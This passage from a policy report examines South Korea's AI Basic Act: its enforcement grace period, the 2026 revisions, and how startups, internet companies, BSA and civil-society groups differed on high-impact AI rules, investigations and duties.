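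The ministry first released its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, and revised them a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. In December, companies had only a draft decree to work from. The survey is good evidence that few startups were ready, but this was partly because the ministry issued its guidelines so late.

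### From the dispute over investigations to the grace period

At the meeting in April 2025, the ministry offered to include exceptions to investigations in the decree. Attendees replied that without criteria, officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked. The ministry then turned to delaying enforcement. Its draft decree of September 2025 came with a grace period for fines, but the ministry had not yet decided its length.

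A grace period for fines alone would not have protected startups from investigations. The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reports that on 29 October, Hwang Jeong-a asked for about three years' relief from both fines and investigations. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the ministry was considering a grace period for investigations too. Two weeks later, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year, but mentioned only fines.

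By the time the Act took effect, the grace period covered investigations as well. According to Shin & Kim, for at least a year the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. This helped startups, although the grace period was shorter than Hwang had wanted. The hiring-software company might benefit less than others, because a complaint that its rankings discriminated against applicants could count as a human rights case.

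The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but a ministry spokesperson said in January 2026 that the authorities might extend it if industry conditions warranted.

### The revision of the rules in 2026

Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still asking the ministry how to comply. Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, of which 212 (46%) concerned transparency. That share is not surprising, because labelling affects far more startups than the high-impact rules do, but companies were also still unsure what counted as high-impact.

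The ministry is revising both the guidelines and the Act. In March it set up a 50-person group to study changes, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller team began drafting clauses from the group's ideas. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*, reports that the team may write alternative clauses where the panels strongly disagree, and that the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

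An amendment passed in October covered access to training data, not these duties, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*. Later that month, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, proposed 19 changes. It complained, among other things, that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers, as Park Dong-hae (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*.

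On 6 November, the government's AI strategy committee decided that rules for companies should clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. Kim Dong-won reported that it made an exception for misuse of AI that endangers lives or basic rights in ways existing laws cannot deal with. The principle is close to what Choi Ji-young had asked for in January, but many others had also asked for clearer standards.

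Lawmakers do not have to follow the committee. According to Ahn Se-jun, a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would expand the high-impact list to include AI that strongly influences job assignments, work allocation and personnel management. If it passed, the hiring-software company could not avoid the duties by moving into staff management. Some of those uses may already be covered under Lee Keun-woo's broad reading of the current list.

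Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports that critics were still complaining on 16 November that it was unclear who owes which duties. They also said the Act lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

The ministry aims to publish its revised guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026). The grace period can also end as early as January. If the guidelines are late and the ministry does not extend the grace period, startups could face investigations and fines before they have clearer criteria.

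## How other groups' positions compared

Startups, internet platforms, foreign software suppliers and civil-society groups that wanted a much stricter law all complained that the Act's criteria were unclear. The other groups' positions are difficult to compare with the Forum's because they spoke at different times. The civil-society groups published their detailed criticism eight weeks before the Assembly voted on 26 December 2024, while nearly all the known criticism from industry associations came after the vote. The Forum is not known to have signed any joint industry statement on the AI bills in 2024.

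The table marks each position as before or after the vote. An empty cell means that no position is known.

| Question | Korea Internet Corporations Association | Startup Alliance | Business Software Alliance (BSA) | Civil-society groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now? | | | Before (2023, on an earlier bill): binding law may be premature. After: welcomes the Act | Before: no need to rush a law with little effect |
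| When should duties begin? | After: following a delay of two to three years | | After: suspend them by amending the Act | Before: minimum safeguards immediately |
| How to define high-impact AI? | After: the Act lacks specific standards | After: the definition is unclear | Before: be more precise. After: list specific uses that involve major decisions | Before: put a longer list in the statute |
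| How far should investigations reach? | After: a simple complaint should not be enough | After: clarify the grounds | After: require clear evidence and a court order | Before: let people who are harmed complain to an independent regulator |
| How to penalise? | | | | Before: punish breaches of high-risk duties and ban some uses |

The Forum has no recorded position for 2024. The three industry groups all objected to investigations, but none is known to have asked for a lower fine, which suggests that the 30 million won fine worried their members as little as it worried startups.

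### What the civil-society groups wanted

In an opinion dated 31 October 2024, Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two other groups objected mainly that the 11 pending bills would change little. Eight of the bills gave operators of high-risk AI nearly the same list of tasks, such as managing risks and having people supervise the system, and Article 34 of the Act repeats that list almost unchanged. None of the bills punished firms for neglecting these tasks. Three let the science minister recommend compliance, which the groups thought too weak. The ministry had said that penalties needed social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions needed none.

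The groups also thought the bills neglected people affected by AI systems' decisions. For example, if a hospital diagnosed patients with another company's software, the bills did not make clear whether the hospital was an operator or a user, and the patient might be neither. Only Hwang Hee's bill gave users a right to an explanation and a right to object or refuse. The groups wanted such rights, and a right to complain to the authorities, for everyone affected, including people who never use the product.

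Only Kwon Chil-seung's bill banned any type of AI, and it left a decree to specify which types. The groups wanted the bans written into the statute, citing the EU's bans on social scoring and on building facial recognition databases from images scraped from the internet. They argued that once companies had built such systems, they would resist a ban. The groups also wanted the list of high-risk areas to include emotion recognition, immigration, court decisions, elections, education, and military and intelligence uses.

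The groups had several reasons for thinking that the bills favoured industry. The state already had a legal basis for promoting AI in the informatization law that the Assembly had rewritten in 2020, and the science ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. People were also already being harmed. The groups cited a worker crushed to death in November 2023 by an industrial robot that mistook the worker for a box, and 240 call-centre staff who lost their jobs after KB Kookmin Bank introduced an AI service. They also objected that every bill put the science ministry in charge. They thought the ministry favoured industry and had shown little interest in human rights, and they wanted an independent regulator.

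AI support already had a legal basis, which further weakens the claim that it needed a new law. The job losses are a less convincing example because none of the duties the groups proposed would have stopped a bank from replacing its staff.

### How industry answered

No industry group is known to have replied directly to the October opinion. The closest thing to an exchange was the science committee's public hearing five weeks earlier, on 24 September, where Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, gave a company's view. Bae said firms already had good reason to behave responsibly because their survival depended on customers' trust. LG used a "red team" to attack its own models and find weaknesses, and reviewed its data for copyright and privacy problems. Bae wanted the law to target misuse instead of the technology itself, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Korea Times' *First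 public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) adds that Bae suggested a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine later.

Yoo Seung-ik, deputy director of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, told the same hearing that the bills left unclear who owed which duties and where people could complain, and asked for effective enforcement. Bae's argument about trust is strongest for a company like LG, whose customers know it and can leave. It is weaker for software that ranks job applications, because applicants do not choose it and may not know it exists.

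The Act gave each side part of what it wanted. Bae got a basic law that left the details for later, and was the minister in charge of them by October 2025. The civil-society groups wanted bans, an independent regulator and mandatory rights assessments, but the Act includes neither of the first two and makes the assessments optional. It does provide for fines and investigations, which makes it stricter on enforcement than the 11 bills the groups had criticised. It also counts the assessment of school pupils as a high-impact area, an area that does not appear in the groups' comparison of those bills. It is unknown whether the groups' opinion caused either change.

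The ministry added the investigation power, Article 40, at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November, and the subcommittee dealt with it in a single day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause*. Industry's criticism came so late partly because, for most of 2024, the provision that companies came to dislike most did not exist. Companies still had five weeks to object before the final vote. Some may have stayed quiet because they wanted the promotion provisions and feared another delay, but no association is known to have said so.

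### The internet companies' change of tone

On 31 December, five days after the vote, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver, Kakao, Coupang, Google Korea and Meta, published a paper that called the Act a paradox, a promotion law that blocks industry. The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* summarises the paper's arguments. The institute said that companies could not tell early in development whether their products would count as high-impact AI, and that the ministry could investigate on a simple complaint, a lower threshold than in other laws. It also objected that the Act imposed broad duties with little technical and financial support, and that South Korea was copying the EU while the United States and Japan regulated more lightly. It wanted the Assembly to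 review and amend the Act promptly.

The complaint about investigations is the strongest of these. The institute overstated the burden by including certification and impact assessments, because the Act only asks firms to make an effort to do either.

Much of the discussion at the science committee's hearing on 25 February 2025 was again about Article 40. According to the Asia Business Daily, the fear was that a company could bring officials to a rival's offices by filing a false report. The association's chair, Park Seong-ho, acknowledged the ministry's promise to use the power as little as possible, and asked it to take care not to infringe operators' rights. Park also asked for a delay of two to three years in applying the duties, and wanted the decree to exempt more products from labelling.

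Park's position on high-impact AI was harder to satisfy. The association's institute had complained in December that the Act lacked specific standards, but Park now worried that defining high-impact AI in subordinate rules would make it difficult to respond quickly as technology changed. Both problems are real, but more specific rules would ease the first while worsening the second, and less specific rules would do the reverse.

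By 23 April Park was asking for a three-year postponement, and a bill proposing one was before the Assembly. The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* quotes Park as saying, "I am not sure if postponement alone is the best solution". Park's example of a bad rule was one requiring a ten-second disclaimer in a short AI voice clip.

A senior science ministry official defended the law in March by saying that AI was developing so fast that the ministry had decided to enact it first and supplement it later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. By then, 65 members of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Society had formed a committee to draft amendments.

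### The software association and the Startup Alliance

KOSA, the software industry association, is not in the table because it mostly collected other people's views. On 6 February 2025 it invited companies and civic groups to comment on the decree. Its chair, Cho Jun-hee, wanted a balance between safety and innovation. Venture Square's *Korea Software Industry Association Opens 'AI Basic Law Subordinate Law Opinion Collection'* reports the announcement, in which KOSA said that the Assembly had passed the Act quickly partly because industry demanded it. KOSA did not say which businesses had pressed for speed.

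KOSA's council on very large AI models, which Bae chaired, held a forum at the National Assembly on 26 February, a day after the hearing. Cho In-cheol, a sponsor of one of the 19 bills, hosted it. Venture Square's *The Super-Large AI Promotion Council Holds a Discussion Forum on Current Issues* lists panelists from Naver, the telecoms companies KT and SK Telecom, and smaller firms such as Twelve Labs. Because its members differed so much in size, the council would have had trouble agreeing on anything more specific than support for the industry.

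KOSA also gained a formal role under the Act. Article 26 allows the ministry to designate an association to promote AI, and Lee Jin-ho of Digital Today reported that the ministry chose KOSA in February 2026. The civil-society groups had opposed this kind of provision in 2024, warning that the associations proposed in several bills could become state-supported business lobbies.

The Startup Alliance was more openly critical. In a report published on 1 April 2025, it listed five problems for the decree to solve:

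- the unclear definition of high-impact AI
- the wide scope of labelling
- overlap with existing laws
- unclear grounds for investigations
- the risk that a few institutions would monopolise AI testing and certification

Startup Alliance warned that rules written without practical advice from industry would probably be excessive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act*.

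At the debate the Alliance co-hosted later that year, its director, Lee Ki-dae, said the rules could push founders who were already considering the United States to leave. One speaker, Park Sang-cheol of Seoul National University, supported a three-year delay to the duties. Another, Jeon Seong-min of Gachon University, called such a delay a stopgap, Venture Square reported. The Alliance's position on a delay is not clear from the debate, so its cell in the table is empty.

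By September 2026 the Alliance was asking for rules "proportional to company size and actual risk". It published a booklet on 12 issues for the Assembly's annual audit of the government, covering investment, working hours and second chances for failed founders as well as AI. Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* reports that the Alliance also wanted changes to privacy and copyright law so that firms could use more training data.

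### Where the interests part

Almost everyone wanted the law to distinguish companies that develop AI from companies that use it in their services, but they disagreed about which should have the heavier duties. The Act defines the two separately but gives both most of the same duties. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce, had asked for a clearer distinction in a February 2023 submission on the previous Assembly's bill. The civil-society groups praised Kim Woo-young's 2024 bill for making the distinction, and CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, criticised the draft decree for not making it.

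On 9 January, BSA (2025) congratulated the Assembly for passing the law and asked for "further amendments over time" on these roles and on the scope of high-risk uses. In its 21 March filing to the ministry, BSA proposed more specifically that a general-purpose model should count as high-impact only if its developer designed it for a high-impact use. The duties in Article 34 would then not apply to a model that people mostly use for translation or emails, even if somebody else built a hiring tool on it.

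This would suit OpenAI or Microsoft, but it could leave the ten-person hiring-software company from the earlier example with all the work, including explaining the results of a model it did not train and could not inspect. BSA did say that developers should disclose a system's known limits, its training data and how they tested it, which would help. A footnote in the Korean text of BSA's filing even assigns the duties of explanation, user protection and human supervision to developers. But the reason it gives, that these duties depend on how a firm customises and deploys the system, fits deployers better. A startup could not know whether BSA's plan was good for it until the decree settled who held these duties.

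The civil-society groups wanted more duties for developers of powerful general-purpose models, including safety measures and a public summary of their training data. That could make things easier for small firms that build on those models, but harder for any startup trying to train a large one. BSA, by contrast, asked the ministry to narrow Article 32, which covers the largest models, so that it applied only to those that were also high-impact. A very large weather-forecasting model would then be exempt.

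Article 36 requires large foreign operators, but not Korean startups, to appoint a domestic representative. BSA wanted to limit this requirement to firms that deploy high-impact AI and have substantial operations in South Korea. Under its proposal, a foreign company that only supplied models to Korean businesses would not need a representative, though a Korean startup with a complaint about its model supplier might find one useful.

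BSA opposed mandatory outside certification because companies would have to give auditors confidential data. It preferred internal testing. Well-known suppliers can do without a certificate more easily than startups can. But a certificate helps a startup only if it can afford one, and the certification monopoly that the Startup Alliance worried about could raise the price.

At the February hearing, Park Seong-ho also criticised the Fair Trade Commission's plans for platform rules, saying they could stop Naver's AI from using Naver's own blogs and maps in its answers. A startup with a rival map service might have welcomed such a restriction. ITIF criticised the priority that the Act gives small firms, arguing in September 2025 that it could prevent the Korean industry from reaching the scale it needs to compete globally.

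BSA's demands grew as the start date approached. In its submission of 15 October 2025 (BSA, *Korea*, 2025), it asked the Assembly to suspend the duties on businesses and to settle the definition of high-impact AI and the division of responsibilities in the Act itself. Ten months later, it asked the ministry to hold back its detailed rules on the largest models until the review of the Act was over (BSA, *Korea*, 2026). A large supplier can wait for a better law, but a startup trying to close a sale may prefer an imperfect rule that it can already follow.
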